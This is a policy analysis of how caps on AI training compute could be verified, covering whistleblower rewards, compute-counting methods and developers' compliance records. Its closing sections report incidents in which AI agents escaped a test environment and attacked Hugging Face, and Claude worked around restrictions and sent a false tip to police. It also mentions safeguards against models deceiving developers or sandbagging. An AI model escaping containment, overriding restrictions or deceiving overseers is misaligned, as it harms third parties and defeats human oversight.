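Bounties attract some people with nothing useful to report, possibly including the SEC's two most prolific correspondents, and someone has to read every message. The SEC can permanently bar a person who makes three frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in the 2025 fiscal year. Dey and colleagues' results suggest that bigger rewards need not lower the average quality of lawsuits, but a lawsuit takes much more effort than an online form, so the same may not be true of tips. A compute regulator could at least check many tips with little effort. For example, if someone reports that a data centre ran one job from March to May, its power bills should show whether it was busy then.

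Companies worry that employees will go straight to the government for the money when a manager could have fixed the problem in a day. This would be a problem for compute reporting, where many errors will be honest miscounts. The SEC doesn't require people to report internally first, but it may pay them more if they do. According to its report for 2021, more than three quarters of the insiders it paid that year had raised the problem inside the company first or knew that a supervisor was aware of it. That figure covers only successful whistleblowers, who may have been more careful than most.

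Retaliation is the best documented of these problems. In the 2010 study, 82% of the named employees who exposed a fraud said that they had lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed, though their accounts may be one-sided. AI employees also have unusually large sums at stake. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said that it fired her for discriminating against a colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't easily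 tell which account is right, and other employees may conclude that objecting is risky.

An AI developer could also fear that a whistleblower will leak its trade secrets. There is little hard evidence on how often this happens. Since 2016, US law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. An employee reporting a hidden training run needs to give its location, its dates and a rough number of chips, but not the code or the model. A private lawsuit is riskier for the developer, because much of the case eventually becomes public.

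### What AI employees can rely on today

California's SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the law itself or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on their response.

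SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law would probably not protect a data centre technician or an accountant who pays the electricity bill, though either might be the first to notice an undeclared run. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards.

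An older California law fills part of this gap by protecting employees in any job who report a violation of a law. The main complaint of Sayidali and colleagues is that it gives little help to someone worried about a dangerous but legal model. A compute cap set by law would reduce this problem, because exceeding the cap or lying about it would be a violation that an employee could report.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can ask follow-up questions without learning who they are. An employee could use the tool to report that a developer had failed to declare a model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. EU-wide protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act was due to start in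 August 2026.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In October the National Whistleblower Center, a US non-profit, was still campaigning for Congress to pass the original Act.

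The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act has advanced further in Congress and is the only one of these measures that would pay whistleblowers. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved its own version 43 to 1 in April, and wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists no further action there.

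| Measure | Status | Whom it helps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | None |
| EU AI Office tool | In use since November 2025 | Anyone who wants to report a breach of the AI Act | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed | AI employees, and contractors in the defence bill version | None |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate only | People who report export violations | 10% to 30% of the fine collected |

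The Senate's text, in the Congressional Record (2026), copies the SEC's percentages and adds several safeguards. Whistleblowers could report anonymously through a lawyer, but to earn a reward they would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. Auditors and compliance staff generally could not claim a reward for information they learned on the job, unless they had told the company at least 120 days earlier or met one of two other exceptions. The 120-day wait gives the company time to act, but some large training runs finish sooner than that. Foreigners would also qualify, which matters because a clerk in a Malaysian warehouse may know more about a diverted shipment than anyone in the United States.

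Under this bill, an insider who exposed a case like that of Applied Materials, which was fined $252 million, could receive between $25 million and $76 million. In its *Issue Brief*, IAPS, a research institute that supports the bill, predicts that new penalties will cover the programme's costs and notes that the SEC's programme has helped to generate over $6 billion in a decade. The bill covers only violations of export law, so a person could earn a reward for reporting smuggled chips but not for reporting that a developer had used legally bought chips for a forbidden training run.

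Adding a percentage reward to California's SB 53 would not be enough to fix this, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A 30% share of that would be $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo put at risk. If the penalty were $2.5 billion, the amount needed to deter a violation worth $500 million with a 20% chance of detection, even a 10% share would be $250 million. A regulator could reasonably cap the reward well below that and still give employees enough reason to report.

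### If 200 people know about a forbidden run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes whistleblower programmes among six possible ways to check compliance with AI rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider these programmes simple and ready to use, but think their effect is uncertain because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

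Suppose that *n* people know about a forbidden run and each has a chance *q* of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 200 people know about a run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the regulator has an 87% chance of hearing about the run. With 20 people, the regulator's chance is only 18%.

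| Chance that each person reports | 20 people know | 200 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% | 33% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% |
| 2% | 33% | 98% |
| 5% | 64% | Over 99.9% |

For a violation worth $500 million, the penalty would have to exceed about $580 million if 200 people knew and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, or about $2.7 billion if only 20 knew. This optimistically assumes that every report leads to a fine. A reward that doubled each person's chance of reporting to 2% would help most where few people knew, because a report is already likely when 200 people know.

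Gaps in legal protection can greatly reduce the chance that anyone reports. If only 20 of the 200 have protection and the other 180 are a fifth as likely to report, the chance of at least one report falls from 87% to 43%.

Assuming that employees decide independently overstates the chance of a report. Colleagues share a boss and a legal department, and often own a lot of the company's shares, so whatever keeps one of them quiet may keep them all quiet. If the company's lawyers have assured everyone that the run is legal, 200 people may believe it. Each person may also assume that someone else will speak up. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the company has persuaded or frightened everyone into silence, and otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting, the average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report from 200 people drops to 49%. The chance from 20 people hardly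 changes, at 17%.

The company also chooses which employees know about a violation. A developer planning to break the cap would pick its most loyal staff and tell others only what their own task required, so a smaller *n* would probably come with a lower *q*. This secrecy slows the work, since engineers who can't discuss a problem with colleagues take longer to solve it.

That cost falls as AI systems do more of the work. If they write the code, launch the jobs and watch for faults, a developer might need 20 people for a run that once took 200. The AI systems would be poor substitutes for the missing witnesses, even if their developer had trained them to report violations. The developer could retrain them or cut off their access to the outside. Copies of one model with the same instructions will also tend to make the same choice. If they all did, 200 copies with a 1% chance of reporting would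 give the regulator only a 1% chance of hearing about the run.

A large training run would still need buildings, chips and power, and the electricians, suppliers and utility staff who provide them depend less on the developer's goodwill than its employees do. They could report a data centre missing from the compute inventory, though most of them would not know what it was computing. A reward programme limited to the developer's employees would exclude these outside workers.

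## How training compute is reported to regulators, and how exact the figures can be

AI developers work out whether a model has passed a reporting threshold for training compute, and take on extra duties if it has. No law in force requires them to certify that they stayed under a compute cap. Developers estimate the compute used, and two standard methods of doing so often differ by around 40%. That difference would matter a great deal to a developer just below a cap, though it rarely matters for a model that used ten times the threshold.

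### The EU's two-week deadline

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to be as capable as the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission, the developer can argue in the same notice that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also impose these duties on an equally capable model below the threshold.

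A developer usually knows the size of a large run before it begins, because committing thousands of chips takes planning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended that the developer first notify the regulator once it has allocated the chips, typically three to four weeks before training. The developer would send more detail after training and again when the model was final. Under a cap, the first notice would be the most valuable, because the regulator could still stop the run.

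The AI Office can also request records about smaller models. Developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission normally identifies by a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, must document the compute and energy they used and give the office these records on request. The office could therefore check the records of a developer that estimated its model's training compute at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of free, open-source models may be exempt from keeping these records unless the model poses a systemic risk, so a developer that wrongly believed its open-source model was under 10²⁵ FLOP might have none to provide.

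The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, including through fines, only on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office made its first requests for information that month. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines on counting compute are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a developer accused of undercounting could challenge the counting rules themselves.

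### California, New York and Illinois

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large computing clusters and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still calling for federal legislation on AI safety, according to EconoTimes.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, describes state laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to National Law Review. It doesn't require developers to file a compute figure with the state. Each developer decides for itself whether the law applies. A developer that decides it isn't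 covered sends no notice, so the state would have no false document to prosecute it over.

California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the EU's AI Act counts only floating-point ones, so a developer that did part of its training in whole-number arithmetic would have a higher total in California. The Californian total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

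A model can therefore cross a threshold long after its main run has ended. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the main run and 3 × 10²³ on each of four updates, the fourth update would take the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over a 10²⁵ threshold. A developer that treated each update as a separate small job would not notice the crossing.

### Counting from the chips and counting from the model

The Commission's hardware formula multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation. The number of chips and the running time come from records, but utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, is harder to determine. It is typically between 20% and 60% when training language models, so a developer that assumed 40% when the true figure was 60% would report only two thirds of its compute.

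Using peak speed can also cause errors, because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. It is roughly twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, which are more precise, so entering the wrong speed in the formula makes the result wrong by about a factor of two. When a chip runs jobs in both formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the higher speed, which may overstate the compute.

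The other method works from the model itself:

*training compute* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

In this formula, *N* is the number of active parameters, which are the adjustable numbers the model uses to process a piece of text. *D* is the number of training tokens, which are words or parts of words. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

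Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the short formula is about 6% too low. The short formula omits the computation that relates each token to the others in the same text, and this computation grows with the text's length. Most of Llama's training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, and only around 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues expect the short formula to become less reliable if developers train mainly on very long texts.

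The hardware method provides a check on this estimate. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If they averaged 40% of that peak, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 67 days. If they averaged 45% over the same 67 days, the total would be about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An error of five percentage points in utilisation therefore changes the total by more than everything the short formula leaves out.

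Many newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token, and a developer should count only the parameters in use. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, putting the full number in the formula would give ten times the correct compute figure. An outsider who knows only the model's total size can easily make this mistake.

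### What each method misses

The hardware method counts all the computing the chips did, whatever training technique the developer used. This makes it hard to omit work by accident, but also hard to exclude work that shouldn't count. If a chip runs a training job and a job for users at the same time, current tools can't measure how much of the chip's computing went to each. The method also misses computing done on other people's hardware, for example when a developer pays to use a rival's model to produce training data.

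Even an honest log is messy, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for each chip. That would save developers a lot of paperwork, but an auditor couldn't draw random chip-hours from an average. A regulator that wanted to sample should therefore require developers to keep the detailed logs.

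The model-based method can separate the stages of training, and a developer can use it before the run starts. But it requires the sizes of the model and its training data, which companies guard more closely than their chip use. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues preferred the hardware method as the main one for regulators, though they recommended that developers report figures from both.

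### How far apart the two results can be

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, which suggests that a few were much further apart. They also cite earlier research in which the two methods never differed by more than a factor of two. Developers can probably produce more exact figures, because they can use their own logs instead of guessing.

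A developer that could choose its method would be tempted to pick the one that gives the lower figure. Erben and colleagues therefore proposed averaging the two figures, but their report uses two different averages. The main text uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together. The annex, which contains the suggested guidance for developers, uses the harmonic mean, which is lower than the geometric mean unless the two figures are equal.

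Suppose one method gives 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other 1.19 × 10²⁵. The geometric mean is 1.006 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10²⁴, which is under it. The two means differ by little more than 1%, but the choice between them would decide whether the developer had to notify anyone. For a cap, using the higher estimate would be safer than using any average, and the developer could still explain why that estimate was wrong.

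### What a 30% margin does to a cap

The Commission's 30% tolerance is reasonable given these differences, but it makes a threshold less exact. A training run reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, or 1.29 × 10²⁵ if the 30% is a share of the true figure instead of the reported one.

To be sure that nobody exceeds a cap, a regulator has to set a lower line for the reported figure:

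*reporting line* = *cap* / (1 + *margin of error*)

With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and a margin of 30%, the most a developer could report is 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An honest developer whose figure is exact would then lose 23% of the compute the cap was meant to allow, and would have reason to complain. The regulator could let developers report up to 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they had proven their figures accurate to within 5%. This would give developers a reason to measure better, because they could then use more compute. The Acid Rain Program has a similar incentive, since plants with accurate monitors need fewer stack tests.

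Tolerances also compound. To spare developers paperwork, Erben and colleagues proposed that they need not track minor training techniques in detail if these together used less than 20% of the compute. If a developer left out that 20% and also estimated the rest 30% too low, a run reported as 9 × 10²⁴ could have used about 1.61 × 10²⁵. The researchers thought errors of this size acceptable because thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart, and mistaking a run of 2 × 10²⁵ for one of 4 × 10²⁵ makes little difference. That reasoning fails under a cap, because a company can plan its run to use up the tolerance.

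The margin of error describes how wrong an honest figure might be. It doesn't account for deliberate understatement, so a developer that wanted to cheat could underreport its compute by less than the margin and blame the method.

### Deciding what counts

A developer that measures every operation correctly may still not know which ones to include in the total. Erben and colleagues proposed counting compute that either directly changes the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's state at that moment. They would exclude most other compute, including failed experiments and the preparation of data that any model could use.

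AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second part is necessary. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have left out more than 99% of the computing. The moves were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them, so all of the computing counts under the test.

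Newer language models are using a larger share of their training compute after the main run. By one rough estimate, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as its main run. For DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, all the training after the main run took about 20% of the total. A developer that reported only the main run would have counted nearly all of Llama's training compute but only about four-fifths of R1's.

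The table gives four invented cases in which a reasonable choice about what to count decides whether a model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Case | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| A developer joins ten models, trained with 9 × 10²⁴ each, into one | 9 × 10²⁴, the largest only | 9 × 10²⁵, all ten |
| It makes three versions of a 6 × 10²⁴ model, spends 10²⁴ on each, and merges them | 9 × 10²⁴, shared training once | 2.1 × 10²⁵, shared training three times |
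| It spends 5 × 10²⁴ training a small model and 10²⁴ running a large one to teach it. The large one took 5 × 10²⁵ to train | 6 × 10²⁴, without the teacher's own training | 5.6 × 10²⁵, with it |
| It spends 3 × 10²⁴ generating reusable training text and 8 × 10²⁴ training on it | 8 × 10²⁴, training only | 1.1 × 10²⁵, both |

Erben and colleagues would use the lower count in all four cases. This is clearly right in the second case, because the developer did the shared training only once. In the first, they chose the lower count for practical reasons and acknowledged that a developer might use it to hide compute. They had seen no evidence of developers doing so, but there was no compute cap to give developers a reason to.

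The last case is the most contentious. The researchers wanted to exclude reusable synthetic text because a company that buys such text can't tell how much compute went into it, and a company that makes its own shouldn't be worse off. But an introductory passage of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that add to a model's compute, and the Commission's guidelines count the compute a developer uses to generate its own synthetic data. A developer that followed the researchers' advice would therefore break the Commission's rule without intending to deceive anyone.

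When one company modifies another's model, regulators also have to decide whose total the original compute counts toward. In the EU, the second company becomes responsible for the model only if its changes use more than a third as much compute as the original training. For an original of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. This protects small firms from having to account for training they didn't do. Under a cap, it would leave a gap, because one company could train a model up to the limit and another could continue training it. A regulator would have to track the compute used over the model's whole history, and the second company might not know the first one's figures.

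What should be counted also depends on what the cap is for. Leaving out failed experiments makes sense when the total is a rough guide to how capable the finished model is. It would defeat a cap like Larsen and Dean's, which limits the share of its computing that a company uses for research, because failed experiments are a large part of research. A developer could need two sets of accounts for the same chips, since a correct entry in one would be wrong in the other.

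### The dispute over 10²⁵

In 2025 Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. They expected the lower figure to cover too many models for regulators to assess, perhaps hundreds by 2026, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They also acknowledged that better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can build an equally capable model with less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

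In late 2026, the debate in the United States was about lowering the threshold. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in posts that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with far less. These included models that had advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the posts, also reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expected this to continue as AI systems took over more of the research.

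Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and described its 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss powerful models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had similarly pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

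David Sacks objected to a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on 30 November. He argued that it would impose costs on smaller developers that large companies could absorb more easily, and that it would cover systems much less capable than the leading ones. His first point is weaker against a rule limited to large developers, as Anthropic proposed, though a small company that grew quickly could still be covered. His second point assumed that leading models used about 10²⁷ FLOP. Four days later, McCandlish's figures showed that some leading models had used less than a tenth of that.

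McCandlish's statement is itself an unaudited report by a company about its own compute. It makes Anthropic look good, since the company believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and it places most of the year's Claude models below California's threshold. But McCandlish also asked for a stricter rule, which a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and acknowledged that publishing the figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage. AI companies generally keep these numbers secret, so there was nothing to compare the statement with.

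Outside estimates had been too high. Vladimir Nesov, a forum user who publishes detailed estimates of AI companies' computing, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he considered how the true figure could be four times lower. Anthropic might have used half as many chips as he had assumed, and 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which would have halved each chip's speed. Although Nesov had followed the subject closely, he could not have told a regulator whether these models were above or below 10²⁶ FLOP. The same post reports McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's figures include the training after the main run, which rules out one obvious reason they might be too low.

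Changing California's threshold would take a new law. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with an annual report recommending changes, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The reports begin in 2027. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that go well beyond SB 53. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes baseline standards for all AI companies, continuing outside checks and a power to cap the use of AI to develop its own successors. Two bills, AB 1 and SB 27, followed in December.

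A lower threshold would put more models close to it, where the choice of method or accounting rule determines whether a model is over. If a cap on training compute had to be lowered too, runs that break the cap would be easier to hide because they would need fewer chips. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s, while one of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 3,200, and reporters have traced smuggled orders of that size.

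## How AI developers' own compliance statements have held up

There are no compute caps to certify yet, so the closest evidence is what AI companies have said about complying with their own safety rules. The record is short and much of it is disputed. In some cases a company argued afterwards about what its rule meant, and in others it didn't know what its own AI systems were doing. California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, but no court has ruled yet.

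### When a published framework works as a certificate

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The developer faces a civil penalty if it doesn't follow the framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. It also faces one if it misleads people about following it. Publishing a framework is therefore much like signing a self-certificate, except that the developer also decides what the framework contains.

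SB 53 doesn't require any executive to sign, though. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have come closer to Sarbanes-Oxley. The April 2024 draft, in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required some developers to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed the narrower SB 53.

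*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to choose their safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they know the technology best, while government bodies verify their claims. So far the state has mostly had to rely on the companies' own statements. Even the reports that large developers must send to a state agency, normally every three months, contain the developers' own assessments of the risks from using their models internally, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

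### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards against such models deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

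OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model, the same document that described how it had complied. In that report, OpenAI also said it was "activating the associated safeguards" for cybersecurity, even though it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in the high category.

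Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have settled any doubt about the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

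If the critics are right, OpenAI broke its own framework, which SB 53 penalises even when a company believes it has complied. An illegal false statement would be harder to prove, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. California sued the company in November, but the case centred on a different event.

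### Exceptions, updates and thinner promises

The Midas Project has accused other companies too. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the group's case that companies drop their commitments when these get in the way of a release. The group campaigns on this issue, and the companies might describe the same events differently.

In August 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok models, said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. A later Grok model scored 49%. One score just below a limit doesn't show manipulation, although a long run of them would look like the pollution readings that Gujarat's auditors placed just under the legal maximum. The coding model is the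 more useful warning for a compute cap. Nobody disputed its score, but xAI could still argue that the limit didn't cover it, and a developer could argue the same about a training run.

Google's case depended on which model its Deep Think reasoning mode was running on. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material improvement. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, the spokesperson's first answer was untrue. But the timing of the release is only circumstantial evidence, and the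 spokesperson may have been misinformed.

Anthropic avoided some of this risk by promising less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy because it commits Anthropic to no particular safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic also removed from the voluntary policy its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Neither change involved a false statement. A company that writes its own rules can always keep its certification accurate by weakening them, but it could not weaken a compute cap set by law.

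Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, sees an advantage in letting companies write the rules because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. This argument is good when applied to tests for deception but weaker for rules on counting chips, although new training methods can make those rules outdated too.

### Scoring 16 companies on their pledges

Disputes reach the news because something went wrong, so they can't show how well companies usually keep their commitments. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) were more systematic in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They wrote a detailed scoring guide for eight commitments companies had made to the Biden administration, then scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its behaviour.

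OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief would need these to copy the model. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure rather than compliance. A company that guards its model weights carefully may say little about how, since the details would help a thief. An outsider therefore can't tell from a score of zero whether the company broke its commitment or kept it without disclosing how. A company can also publish a convincing description of a safeguard that doesn't work. Chip counts would be easier to disclose to a regulator, because a total reveals much less about a company's defences than a description of its security does.

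### What California alleges about OpenAI's testing

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain the models. It also alleges that these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies.

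Bonta also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it found out about the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is true, OpenAI didn't knowingly hide the attack while it was happening, but it also wasn't exercising constant oversight.

A statement can count as false certification whether the company "ignored" the signs or "missed" them. If OpenAI saw the signs and kept assuring people that its tests were under control, it was saying something it knew to be doubtful. If it missed them, a court would have to decide how much monitoring was reasonable for a company that had made such a promise.

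The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and impose civil penalties. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

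California had earlier said that the hack, which OpenAI itself disclosed, fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it if someone dies or is injured, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

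California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI may never have presented the 27 as a full list, so the difference doesn't prove that it lied. Both numbers come from OpenAI and omit any incident that nobody noticed, just as a developer's log would omit an undeclared training run.

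Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has cooperated. Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively and published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The European Commission has separately asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

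### Anthropic and the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's incidents seem to have been less serious, but it was also slow to notice at least one of them. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

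In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

To its credit, Anthropic volunteered this information. But if someone had asked the company in August to certify that its evaluations had not interfered with any police website, an executive might have signed a false statement in good faith. A heavier penalty for lying would have made the certification more accurate only if it persuaded the company to investigate more thoroughly first.

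Ambiguous rules have a different remedy, which is for a regulator to interpret them in advance. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a regulator with its own definition of long-range autonomy could have told OpenAI before the release whether the safeguards applied. A regulator of compute could likewise require developers to ask about doubtful cases before a training run begins. A developer that asked and then ignored the answer couldn't easily claim later that it had misunderstood.

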